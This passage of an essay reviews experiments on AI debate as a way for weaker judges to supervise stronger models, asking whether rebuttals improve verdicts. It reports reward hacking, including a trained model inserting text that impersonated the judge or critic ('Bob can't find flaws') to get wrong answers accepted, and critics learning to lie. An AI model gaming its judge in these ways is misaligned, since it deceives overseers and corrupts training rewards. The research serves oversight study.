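Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models for simultaneous debates in which each side speaks once, so there are no rebuttals. Judges were about as accurate as they had been with two speeches per side, which the researchers took as further evidence that the judge wasn't sensitive to refutations in the second speech.

But a shorter debate differs from a longer one with the rebuttals cut out. A model trained to give a single speech may put its best quotation and its best objection in that speech, so equal accuracy could mean that the same useful material moved from the second speech to the first.

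Judges were also about as accurate with one-speech consultancies as with two-speech ones. A second speech added little even when it contained no rebuttal, perhaps because the strongest quotations had already appeared in the first. The result is therefore less specific to rebuttals than it first seems.

The one-speech test is more informative about training because, with one speech per side, debate and double consultancy differ only in how the models learned to write their speeches. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every version of the debate-trained model than with any version of the consultancy-trained one. The difference was statistically significant except against the final consultancy version.

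So training against an opponent can give debate an advantage over double consultancy even without rebuttals. The two-speech results fit this too. Debate's accuracy rose by about four points over training while double consultancy's showed no upward trend, so most of the gap probably opened during training. The early debates also had second speeches, which seem to have helped little. Debaters could have become better at rebuttal as they trained, but the one-speech test shows that debate can gain an advantage without that improvement.

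### The experimenters' three explanations

Arnesen and colleagues give three reasons, other than rebuttal, why debate might beat single consultancy. One is that a judge who hears two cases has more chances to find a strong argument. Sometimes the text contains a decisive passage for the right answer and nothing comparable for the wrong one. This would explain the four-point gain from combining separate scores.

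Another explanation is that the judge can compare the cases when it reads them together. "The family talks about money" may sound convincing alone but weak beside a passage in which a character states the purpose of the journey. The three-point gain from double consultancy supports this explanation.

The remaining explanation is about what the models learn. A consultant can win by exploiting a quirk of the judge, such as a liking for confident repetition. This is less likely to work for a debater whose speech appears next to a better-supported one, so training rewards it less. This explanation could account for the last two points, and the models' behaviour gives it some support. By the end of training, debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. Consultants used 70% fewer quotations, but their results varied so much that this change was barely statistically significant.

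The experimenters also had GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge, decide the same contests. The two judges' win rates for the different versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The debaters seem to have learned to argue in ways that work on judges in general, while the consultants seem to have learned to persuade one particular judge.

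On this account, the opponent helps mainly by being present. Its speech gives the judge something to compare with, and anticipating that comparison makes the other side argue better. This is a weaker safeguard than the one in the original theory. When asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would also reward manipulation, Michael answered that we would have to rely on the other debater to point it out. That works only if the judge heeds the objection. Comparing the two speeches can expose an empty case, but a dishonest case with plenty of genuine quotations might persuade the judge until someone explains what is wrong with it.

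### The gap is larger on hard questions

The results differ between easy and hard questions, which the averages don't show. Before the self-play training, Arnesen and colleagues let the debater choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly 66% of the time. They treated the questions where it chose correctly as easy and the rest as hard.

| Format | Accuracy, easy questions | Gain | Accuracy, hard questions | Gain |
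|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | – | 56.7% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 5.7 | 59.3% | 2.6 |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 3.0 | 62.0% | 2.7 |
| Debate | 82.5% | 0.3 | 65.7% | 3.7 |

Moving from single consultancy to debate adds 9.0 points in both groups. On easy questions, almost all of that gain comes from the steps before debate, when no one can rebut. On hard questions, the step from double consultancy to debate is the largest of the three steps and accounts for about two-fifths of the gain. When the two groups are weighted by size, the overall gap between debate and double consultancy is about 1.5 points, slightly less than the difference between the rounded figures of 77% and 75%. About 86% of that gap comes from the hard questions.

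This result weakens the claim that judges gain nothing from rebuttals, because it is what we'd expect if rebuttals mattered. A good quotation may settle an easy question by itself. On a hard question, a plausible quotation may also support the wrong answer, and the judge may need someone to explain why that quotation is misleading.

It is not strong evidence in their favour either. The hard group contains only about 147 questions, so 3.7 points amounts to five or six of them. Averaging over several versions of the models makes the estimate steadier, but each version faced the same small set of questions. Debate training could also explain the pattern, since a model that has learned to quote more of the story may help most when the relevant passage is hard to find. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing the judge the debate-trained models' transcripts on hard questions,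 with and without the second speeches.

### Taking out rebuttals left most of the refutation in

Arnesen and colleagues say their finding is about "explicit refutation". But their consultants were also told to attack the rival answer, so the comparison supports only a narrower claim about rebuttals.

These speakers could often guess which arguments they needed to attack. Suppose the question is why a captain turned the ship around, and the two answers are a fuel shortage and a mutiny. A consultant defending "fuel" has read the story and knows that the case for mutiny will probably rely on the scene where the crew complains. The consultant can write, "The crew grumbles, but nobody refuses an order," without seeing the other case. In double consultancy, the judge reads this objection alongside the argument it answers.

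The 75% accuracy of double consultancy therefore includes any benefit from pre-emptive refutation, which could be zero or large. Measuring that benefit would require a version of double consultancy in which neither side may mention the rival answer. A drop in accuracy would mean that refutation had been helping, while an unchanged 75% would mean that the judge gains from the two positive cases alone.

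The opponent's argument is also much easier to guess in reading-comprehension debates than in the debates the theory describes, because there are only two answers and only a few passages in a short story bear on them. In the long calculation from the previous section, Bob couldn't have known that Alice would go wrong at step 694 until he saw her numbers. When an argument can go wrong in a thousand places, an attack written in advance will usually miss the error, and a critique or rebuttal is needed to identify it. Reading-comprehension questions with two fixed answers are therefore a poor test of whether rebuttals help.

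### A judge that answers without reasoning

The judge had little opportunity to work through a rebuttal. The experimenters instructed it to give only a debater's name and a confidence figure, and measured its confidence from the probability it assigned to each name. To use a rebuttal properly, a judge has to find the original claim, reread the quotation and decide whether the objection is fair. A model that must answer immediately has to do all of this without writing down any intermediate steps.

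The judge's training may have led it to give later speeches even less weight. For the consultancies borrowed from Khan and colleagues, the experimenters showed the judge only the first speech but gave it the verdict a person had reached after the third. They justified this partly by noting that Khan and colleagues had found no benefit from extra rounds. These examples contained no rebuttals, so they can't have directly taught the judge to ignore them, but training it to predict a final verdict from an opening speech may have encouraged it to decide early.

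Letting judges reason in writing, the obvious remedy, did not help them in 2024. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also had their judges give only an answer by default, and when they asked for written reasoning first, accuracy either fell or did not change significantly. They suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may lead it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. However, they tested written reasoning and the number of rounds separately, so their results don't show whether a judge that reasons benefits more from later rounds. Models have also become far better at reasoning since then, so this finding is among the least likely to apply to current models.

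### More rounds did not help either

If rebuttals help judges, longer debates should usually produce better verdicts. Khan and colleagues tested this on 400 QuALITY questions, with GPT-4-Turbo debating itself for up to six rounds. Their main experiments used three rounds so that a debater could criticise the opponent in the second and answer criticism in the third. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same.

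Later rounds contain new quotations as well as rebuttals, so neither was helping on balance. Khan and colleagues infer that the side defending the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. But another of their measurements suggests the opposite. When GPT-4-Turbo chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech, it rated the wrong side's drafts lower in later rounds and the right side's higher. Perhaps later speeches did help the right side, but rarely by enough to change a verdict.

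Consultancy improved with more rounds, possibly because the judge could question the consultant and became less inclined to agree with it. So extra conversation could help a model judge in the same setting where extra debate did not.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much quotations and the debaters' own arguments each helped the judge. Judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The debaters' arguments, including any rebuttals, helped the wrong side more overall. This fits the view that judges gain from seeing evidence for both answers. But the quotation-only condition removed every argument, including the openings, so the test doesn't show that rebuttals in particular did harm.

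The same researchers' results with human judges give some reason for caution. When these judges reached the wrong verdict in a debate, the researchers blamed poor quotations by the honest side in 67% of cases. In 26%, a failure to respond adequately to the opponent also played a part. None of the judges who answered a survey said they usually decided after the first round. Missing rebuttals may therefore have led people to some wrong verdicts, even though extra rounds didn't help the models.

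Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, going beyond reading comprehension to include mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images, with 128 questions from each task. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, even though the later rounds called for refutation. In the second round, the experimenters told each debater to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument and criticise it. In the third, they told each debater to respond to the opponent's criticisms.

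This evidence is broader than that of Arnesen and colleagues because in most of these tasks the judge could see everything the debaters saw, so later rounds did not depend on revealing more of a hidden text. It is also harder to attribute the result to the stories in QuALITY, although Kenton and colleagues suspected that those questions give no advantage to a debater who points out an opponent's flaws. On logic problems, they found that the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly but the judge had failed to use it.

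However, their debaters hadn't been trained to win debates. Kenton and colleagues call the result a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, but add that training might change it because models could learn to use later rounds better. Arnesen and colleagues did train their two-speech debaters to win, and the second speeches still brought no clear benefit, but those debaters were small models arguing about short stories.

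### Does seeing both sides help when nothing is hidden?

Whether judges benefit from hearing a second case also depends on the setting. When the judge can't read the passage, a second speaker provides a second set of quotations. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read it too, and suggest that some of the benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than from checking answers better.

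In preliminary tests on programming problems that the judge could see in full, they added a second consultant. With one pair of models, the judge did no better than with a single consultant, and with another it did significantly worse. The two consultants were free to agree, so the judge didn't always hear opposite sides. Even so, a second one-sided case is not always useful when the judge already has all the evidence.

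## The view that one critique helps and further replies do not

When the judge can see the whole problem, a second speaker has no hidden evidence to reveal but can still check the answer. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how much of that checking the judge needs to read. For the stronger pairs of models, one critique made the judge much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and later speeches made almost no difference.

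This claim differs from the one in the previous section. A critic that disagrees with an answer is refuting it, so these results are compatible with refutation being what makes debate work. They are evidence against the need for further replies after the critique.

### How the experiment worked

A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution, reasons about it in writing and states whether it agrees. The proposer and critic then exchange further speeches, both writing at the same time in each round. A weaker model from the same family decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

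Elasky and colleagues count every speech after the critic's opening as a rebuttal, so removing the rebuttals removes the proposer's defence of its answer as well as the critic's later attacks. The critic's opening is substantial because it includes the reasoning behind its stance, which on a programming problem can mean working through several test inputs by hand.

The programming problems came from CodeContests+, a set of competition tasks with hidden tests. The logic puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids and must then produce exactly the right output grid. In the original version of the article, Elasky and colleagues explain that they chose tasks whose answers software can check so that they could tell whether the verdicts were right. The debaters were better solvers than their judges, and the gap was much larger on the puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro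 solved 63% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%. On code, Qwen3.5-122B solved 74% of the problems and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65%.

The judge ruled on the answers in four conditions:

- *Answer alone*: the problem and the proposer's answer.
- *Full consultancy*: the same, plus further speeches in which the proposer defends its answer.
- *Openings-only debate*: the answer and the critic's opening.
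- *Full debate*: the answer, the critic's opening and all the rebuttals.

The consultant here defends an answer it chose itself. That makes consultancy a harder baseline to beat than the version with assigned sides.

### Three pairs gained and two did not

On code, full debate raised the macro-F1 of the larger Qwen pair by 14.0 points over full consultancy. On the puzzles, it raised the score by 14.0 points for the Gemini pair and by 15.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. The puzzle estimates are rough because there were only about 120 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus pair runs from 6 to 26 points.

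Two other pairs, both tested on code, showed no significant gain. The change was +1.4 points for gpt-oss-120B judged by gpt-oss-20B, and −0.2 for Qwen3.5-35B judged by the much smaller Qwen3-4B. With almost 1,000 problems per pair, the experiment would probably have detected a gain of three to five points, so debate is unlikely to have helped these judges much.

About half of the larger Qwen pair's gain came from the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. Removing those instructions raised the consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774, but the debate score only from 0.833 to 0.847. The gap shrank from 14.1 points to 7.3, which is the fairer estimate for this pair because the original prompt made the judge worse at consultancy.

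A stronger judge also narrowed the gap. When Qwen3.5-122B judged transcripts written by copies of itself, debate was 3.3 points ahead with the original prompt and 1.9 points ahead with the simpler one, though the second lead was not statistically significant. Debate scores hardly changed in any of these variations. The critique raised the weaker judge to roughly the level the stronger judge reached without much help.

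Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who read the critique scored within three points of the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic was little or no better than the unaided judge. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, since a critic who can't tell good answers from bad has nothing useful to add.

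### Most of the gain comes from rejecting wrong answers

On code, the larger Qwen proposer was right about 737 times in 1,000. After full consultancy, its judge accepted about 160 of the 263 wrong answers and rejected about 35 of the right ones. After full debate, it accepted about 87 wrong answers and rejected about 34 right ones, so nearly all of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers.

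Macro-F1 emphasizes that improvement because it gives equal weight to the judge's scores on right and wrong answers. The score on right answers rises only from 0.88 to 0.92, while the score on wrong answers rises from 0.51 to 0.74, so the average rises by about 14 points.

The next table gives both kinds of error for the pairs that gained, as percentages of all problems. The first figure in each cell is how often the judge accepted a wrong answer, and the second is how often it rejected a right one.

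| Pair and task | Answer alone | Full consultancy | Openings-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen, code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini, puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus, puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |

A consultant argues for its answer whether or not it is right. On the puzzles, its explanations helped judges recognise correct grids they couldn't have worked out themselves, but also led them to accept more wrong ones. A critic gives the judge a reason to doubt the answer, and often something specific to check, such as a cell in the grid that breaks the proposer's rule.

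The pattern changes when the baseline is the answer alone. Without any speeches, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct grids. With the critique, it rejected almost no correct grids but accepted slightly more wrong ones, so the critique helped this judge only by making it better at recognising correct grids. Gemini made fewer errors of both kinds, with the larger drop in rejections of correct grids.

If the verdicts are used as training rewards, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. A model rewarded for flawed work learns to produce more of it, while missing a reward for good work mostly just means a lost opportunity to learn.

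### What happened when the judge never saw the rebuttals

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems to the comparison. The scores below are macro-F1, and "smaller Qwen" means Qwen3.5-35B judged by Qwen3-4B.

| Pair and task | Problems | Answer alone | Full consultancy | Openings-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | 120 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
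| Opus, logic | 119 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Larger Qwen, code | 976 | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss, code | 975 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 988 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Larger Qwen, mathematics | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Smaller Qwen, mathematics | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

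In seven of the eight rows, full and openings-only debate are less than two points apart, and neither is consistently ahead. The exception is the smaller Qwen pair on mathematics, where the judge scored five points lower with the rebuttals than without them.

For the three pairs that gained in the original experiment, the difference between full and openings-only debate was not statistically significant. On the puzzles, that is weak evidence by itself, because a test on 120 puzzles could easily miss a real effect. The individual verdicts are more informative. The two formats led to the same verdict on 99.2% of problems for Gemini, 94.1% for Opus and 96.3% for the larger Qwen pair on code. Rebuttals changed only one of Gemini's 120 verdicts, so they can't have changed its accuracy on these puzzles by more than 0.8 percentage points.

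The few changes also did not tend to be improvements. On code, the larger Qwen judge changed 36 of its 976 verdicts and its error rate rose by 0.8 points, so about 22 verdicts went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. Opus changed seven verdicts, four for the better.

These judges responded to later speeches when there was no critic. The consultant's defence of its answer changed 42 of Opus's 119 verdicts. So the critique seems to have decided most verdicts before the rebuttals began.

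The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, behaved differently. On code, rebuttals changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting an answer to accepting it, but its error rate barely changed.

The openings-only format is also cheaper. Elasky and colleagues estimate that, for the Opus pair, a full debate costs about $1.55 per puzzle, compared with $0.76 for the critic's opening and a verdict. They suggest that someone who only needs a verdict could let the judge decide from the answer and one independent critique.

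### The critique already contains the refutation

One programming problem shows how a good objection helps a judge. The task is to build a tree, a network of points branching out from a root, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. A point's subtree is that point and everything that branches from it. With n points, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every point except the root branches directly from it. The root's subtree then has size n, and the other n − 1 subtrees each have size 1.

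The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n. When the judge saw only the program, it retraced the sample inputs and a trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the true minimum for s was 2n − 1. The judge then tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total could not be lower than 5, and rejected the program.

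Elasky and colleagues note that the critic didn't have to solve a new problem and the judge didn't have to become an expert programmer. This closely resembles the process Irving and colleagues described. The example comes from a full debate, though, so it illustrates how refutation helps but doesn't establish which speech was needed.

Arnesen and colleagues measured the value of reading the opponent before replying by comparing double consultancy with debate. Elasky and colleagues' critic has already read the answer when it first speaks, so removing the rebuttals still leaves the first response to the other side. In the terms of Irving and colleagues' theory, openings-only debate keeps Alice's first move, x, and Bob's reply, y, and removes only the later moves. In both experiments, later speeches added little, but Elasky and colleagues' judges improved a great deal after reading one refutation,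 so their results don't support the broader idea that judges don't use refutation.

### Few of the debates contained a dispute

The critic was free to agree with the proposer and usually did. It disagreed in 30% of the Gemini debates, 21% of the Opus debates and 23% of the larger Qwen pair's debates on code. In the rest, both speakers started on the same side, so they usually had nothing to refute in their rebuttals.

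This makes the 94–99% agreement between full and openings-only verdicts less striking. If all 36 changed verdicts on code came from the roughly 220 disputed debates, rebuttals changed about 16% of the verdicts there. For Opus, the same calculation gives seven out of 25, or 28%. These are upper limits, because the Qwen judge sometimes changed its verdict after both debaters had agreed. Even so, rebuttals may change verdicts considerably more often in disputed debates than in debates overall, and reporting the disputed debates separately would show whether they do.

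There were also few mistakes that a reply could have corrected. A proposer's rebuttal is most useful when the critic attacks a correct answer, which happened in only 0.8% of the Gemini debates, 1.7% of the Opus debates and 3.5% of the larger Qwen pair's debates on code. Critics more often endorsed a wrong answer, as in 20% of the Opus debates. Another round doesn't help much in those cases unless the critic changes its position, because neither debater is arguing that the answer is wrong.

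### Debate compared with reading the answer alone

Comparing debate with full consultancy can overstate the benefit of debate, because a consultant's speeches sometimes make the judge less accurate than it would be with no speeches at all. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with full debate and 0.682 with full consultancy, an apparent gain of 6.4 points. But it scored 0.750 when it read only the answer. The critic recovered the accuracy lost to one-sided argument, but a developer could have avoided that loss by leaving the speeches out.

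The larger Qwen pair on mathematics is a milder case. Full debate beat full consultancy by 15.5 points but beat the answer alone by only 4.9. The critic's opening without the rebuttals beat the answer alone by 6.8 points. The choice of baseline matters much less on the puzzles and for the larger Qwen pair on code, where debate beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points.

Debate did better than full consultancy in five of the eight rows. It did clearly better than the answer alone in three rows and modestly better in one. The second comparison is more useful to someone deciding whether to add a critic to an existing grader, because most existing graders read only the answer.

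Two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, had found much worse results for debate in February 2026. They tested GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as its judge, and two small Qwen models, on programming tasks and an earlier set of ARC puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the answers generally worked as well or better. In programming debates where two GPT-5-mini proposers each defended their own solution, the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with the answers alone.

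They first blamed credulous judges, who saw two confident debaters and assumed that at least one must be right. In the later work, they attributed the programming result to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. For 1–10 January that means ten days, but the test accepted only nine, so a judge who accepted two sensible ten-day solutions was marked wrong twice. Faulty tests can't explain the puzzle results, however, where showing judges only the answers also worked as well as the best format with speeches. The later experiments used stronger models and a single proposer, and either change could have contributed to the improvement.

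The mathematics results have a weakness that originally led Elasky and colleagues to leave mathematics out. Models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on recently published problems. Because the judge rules only on the final answer, a critic can find a real error in the working and still push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Code and puzzles are better tests of whether a refutation helps, because a real failure there means the answer is wrong.

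### Is this really debate?

Julian Michael, who had worked on the earlier hidden-text experiments, said in a comment on the article that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". He argued that research on supervising stronger models should test an adversarial game, in which one debater wins only if the other loses.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is not adversarial. They adapted the open debate of Kenton and colleagues (2024), but at Zachary Kenton's suggestion they let the critic choose its side too, because the consultant in their baseline chooses what to defend. They also described possible training rewards. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose when they are wrong and gain nothing when they are right. Elasky and colleagues want to train models on this game and on the fully adversarial one.

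Another reason Elasky and Nakasako had given for letting debaters choose is that developers may not want to train models to argue deliberately for wrong answers. That is a reasonable concern about training, but it doesn't answer Michael's point about testing, since a system that needs supervision may argue for a wrong answer without being told to.

Elasky and colleagues' critics rarely attacked correct answers, so one critique was usually enough. A critic that must oppose every answer will raise a false objection to every correct one, and the proposer's rebuttal may then be the only thing that stops the judge from believing that objection. Removing the rebuttal might therefore do much more harm if the critic were forced to disagree or trained to win.

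But an adversarial format doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides, and the debates had mixed effects on weaker model judges. When the researchers didn't try to influence the judges' prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

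### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

Michael also objected that debate could score higher than consultancy just by making the judge accept fewer answers, even if the judge became no better at telling which ones were right. Consultancy makes a judge more willing to accept answers, and macro-F1 penalises a judge that accepts nearly everything.

A judge's macro-F1 does depend on how often it accepts answers, even when it guesses. If half of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 50% of answers at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random has a macro-F1 of 0.40. (Michael's comment gives 0.18 for the second judge, which is too low for macro-F1.)

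Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating how much of their gain could have come from this effect. If a share b of the answers is correct and a judge accepts a share p at random, its expected macro-F1 is approximately

½ × [2bp / (b + p) + 2(1 − b)(1 − p) / (2 − b − p)]

For the larger Qwen pair on code, b was 0.737. The judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges accepting answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, about one point apart. The actual difference was 14 points, so the judge's greater reluctance to accept answers after debate can't explain it.

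They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which adds the share of right answers accepted to the share of wrong answers rejected and subtracts 1. Random guessing scores 0 on average, however often the judge accepts. Debate scored significantly higher on J than full consultancy in all five cases where it had gained on macro-F1. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the same two shares, so the gain in J is twice the gain shown. All figures are percentage points gained by full debate over full consultancy.

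| Pair and task | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | 14.0 | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| Opus, logic | 15.7 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Larger Qwen, code | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Larger Qwen, mathematics | 15.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 6.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Every figure in the table is statistically significant, which answers the charge that the gains are an illusion. But Michael was right that the size of the gains depends on the choice of score. On mathematics, the larger Qwen pair's gain looks as big as the gains on code and logic by macro-F1, but it is less than half as big by balanced accuracy and only 2.5 points by plain accuracy.

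The dispute has little bearing on the rebuttals. On the three original pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in at least 94% of cases, and that figure doesn't depend on any scoring formula.

### One model family at a time, and no training

Every judge came from the same model family as its debaters. A reader of the article pointed out that this could bias the results in either direction. Related models may understand each other's arguments unusually well, which would make the critique more helpful. They may also share blind spots, so the critic may miss the same errors as the judge. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were the more likely problem. If they are right, a critic from another family might help more. A rebuttal might also be more useful if the critic and proposer came from different families and noticed different things.

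The experiments also measured only the verdicts on finished debates. Nobody trained the debaters to win or used the verdicts to improve the proposer. Elasky and colleagues say that the rebuttals may add nothing, or that current models may not yet be able to use later rounds but could learn to. Kenton and colleagues (2026), who did train debaters, found that an extra reply can make up for a weaker judge.

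Rebuttals may also affect which answer a system selects without changing many verdicts. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many answers to each question, along with critiques and rebuttals, then used a weaker judge's confidence to favour some answers over others. Adding a rebuttal made the selected answer correct more often on programming tasks and on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, but less often on proofs in the formal language Lean. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, and the judge had to answer without reasoning.

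The programming and puzzle results needn't contradict Elasky and colleagues' findings. Suppose a judge accepts two answers to the same question, with 70% confidence in the wrong one and 60% in the right one. If a rebuttal raises the judge's confidence in the right answer to 90%, neither verdict changes, but a system that keeps the highest-scoring answer now picks the right one.

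## The view that rebuttals help when judges are weak and debaters are trained

Rebuttals could still be useful in training even if they hardly change the verdicts on finished debates, a possibility Elasky and colleagues are careful not to rule out. During training, each verdict becomes a reward, and the debaters gradually learn what the judge will accept. Rebuttals that change few verdicts at the start could matter much more once a critic has learned to win with false objections.

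Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model on mathematics with and without a critic. When the judge could reason for itself, rebuttals did not help. When the experimenters weakened the judge, adding a rebuttal kept its verdicts more accurate, and the trained model solved more problems. Yet the rebuttals the model learned to write were full of capital letters and accusations, so it isn't obvious how they helped.

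### Training against a judge that stays the same

The Google DeepMind team used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they did not train. Both are well behind current models. The judge solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

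The experiment used the formats A, AB and ABA. In A, Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. AB adds a critique by Bob, and ABA adds Alice's reply to it.

One model plays both Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each role, and reasons in private before it speaks. The judge votes eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remaining share. Alice's rebuttal earns the same reward as her solution. These rewards don't depend on the correct answers, which the experimenters used only to measure accuracy and, in a separate comparison run, to reward Alice for being right.

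For each problem, the training software picks one speech at random. It generates everything before that speech once, then generates several versions of the speech and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. The model learns only from the chosen speech. When that speech is the rebuttal, every version answers the same critique of the same solution.

The judge always rules on Alice's original answer, so she can't use her rebuttal to correct it. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they keep only her first speech once training is over. The critique and rebuttal are meant to make the rewards more accurate. The experiment therefore measures whether later speeches help a model learn to give better answers.

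### What a critique achieved without a rebuttal

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers, but this was a gain of only two percentage points. The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. In format A, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient fell. In AB, both held up for much longer. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and has to rely on further training not to make the model worse.

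In format A, Alice learned to add commentary to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained it. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could also have been typed already or have arrived later in the afternoon. Her solution included "Bob can't find flaws", although this format has no Bob. The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer.

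A genuine critique can stop this. In one AB debate, Alice's solution depended on a cubic equation having three positive roots, but she had checked only a condition on its derivative, which isn't enough. Bob, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the equation has only one real root at the value she had chosen. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with Bob and rejected the answer.

Some of AB's stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Both changes would delay reward hacking even with a useless critic, but they explain AB's higher peak less well. The peak figures combine three runs of A and four of AB. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that AB's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation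 treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Two sets of preliminary runs also bear on the views in earlier sections. In the first, the judge saw two solutions side by side and picked the better one. If judges gain mainly from comparing cases, this should have helped, but the model learned to hack this judge faster than one that saw a single solution. The setup doesn't match debate exactly, since the two solutions could give the same answer and neither criticised the other. In the second, using an untrained critic worked no better than using none.

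### Why a weaker judge might need the rebuttal

The standard judge could often answer Bob by itself. In one AB debate, Alice had to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. She correctly answered 64 and 1/4. Bob objected that she had contradicted herself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge recalculated the two sequences as 6, 4, 8/3 and −2, 0, 0, and found that both have a fixed ratio. It also confirmed that a first term of zero gives no solution, so a rebuttal from Alice could have added little.

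The experimenters then removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve a problem on its own. They expected such a judge to depend more on the debaters. If Bob claims an error that doesn't exist, the judge can't easily discover this itself, and Alice's rebuttal may be the only thing that exposes the false claim.

With the weakened judge, ABA kept verdicts more accurate than AB, and AB more accurate than A, including on the held-back problems. ABA with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as AB with the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, ABA had no advantage over AB, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to that judge already holding up well. This fits the results of Elasky and colleagues, whose judges also used one critique well and gained nothing from further replies.

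A weak judge can't be the whole explanation. The judge used by Arnesen and colleagues also had to answer without reasoning, and its debaters had trained to win, yet the second speeches brought no clear benefit. The task may account for the difference. A mathematics judge has the whole solution and can check a rebuttal against a particular line, which a judge who can't see the story is unable to do. Alice also had something definite to correct, because her critic had learned to lie about her solution.

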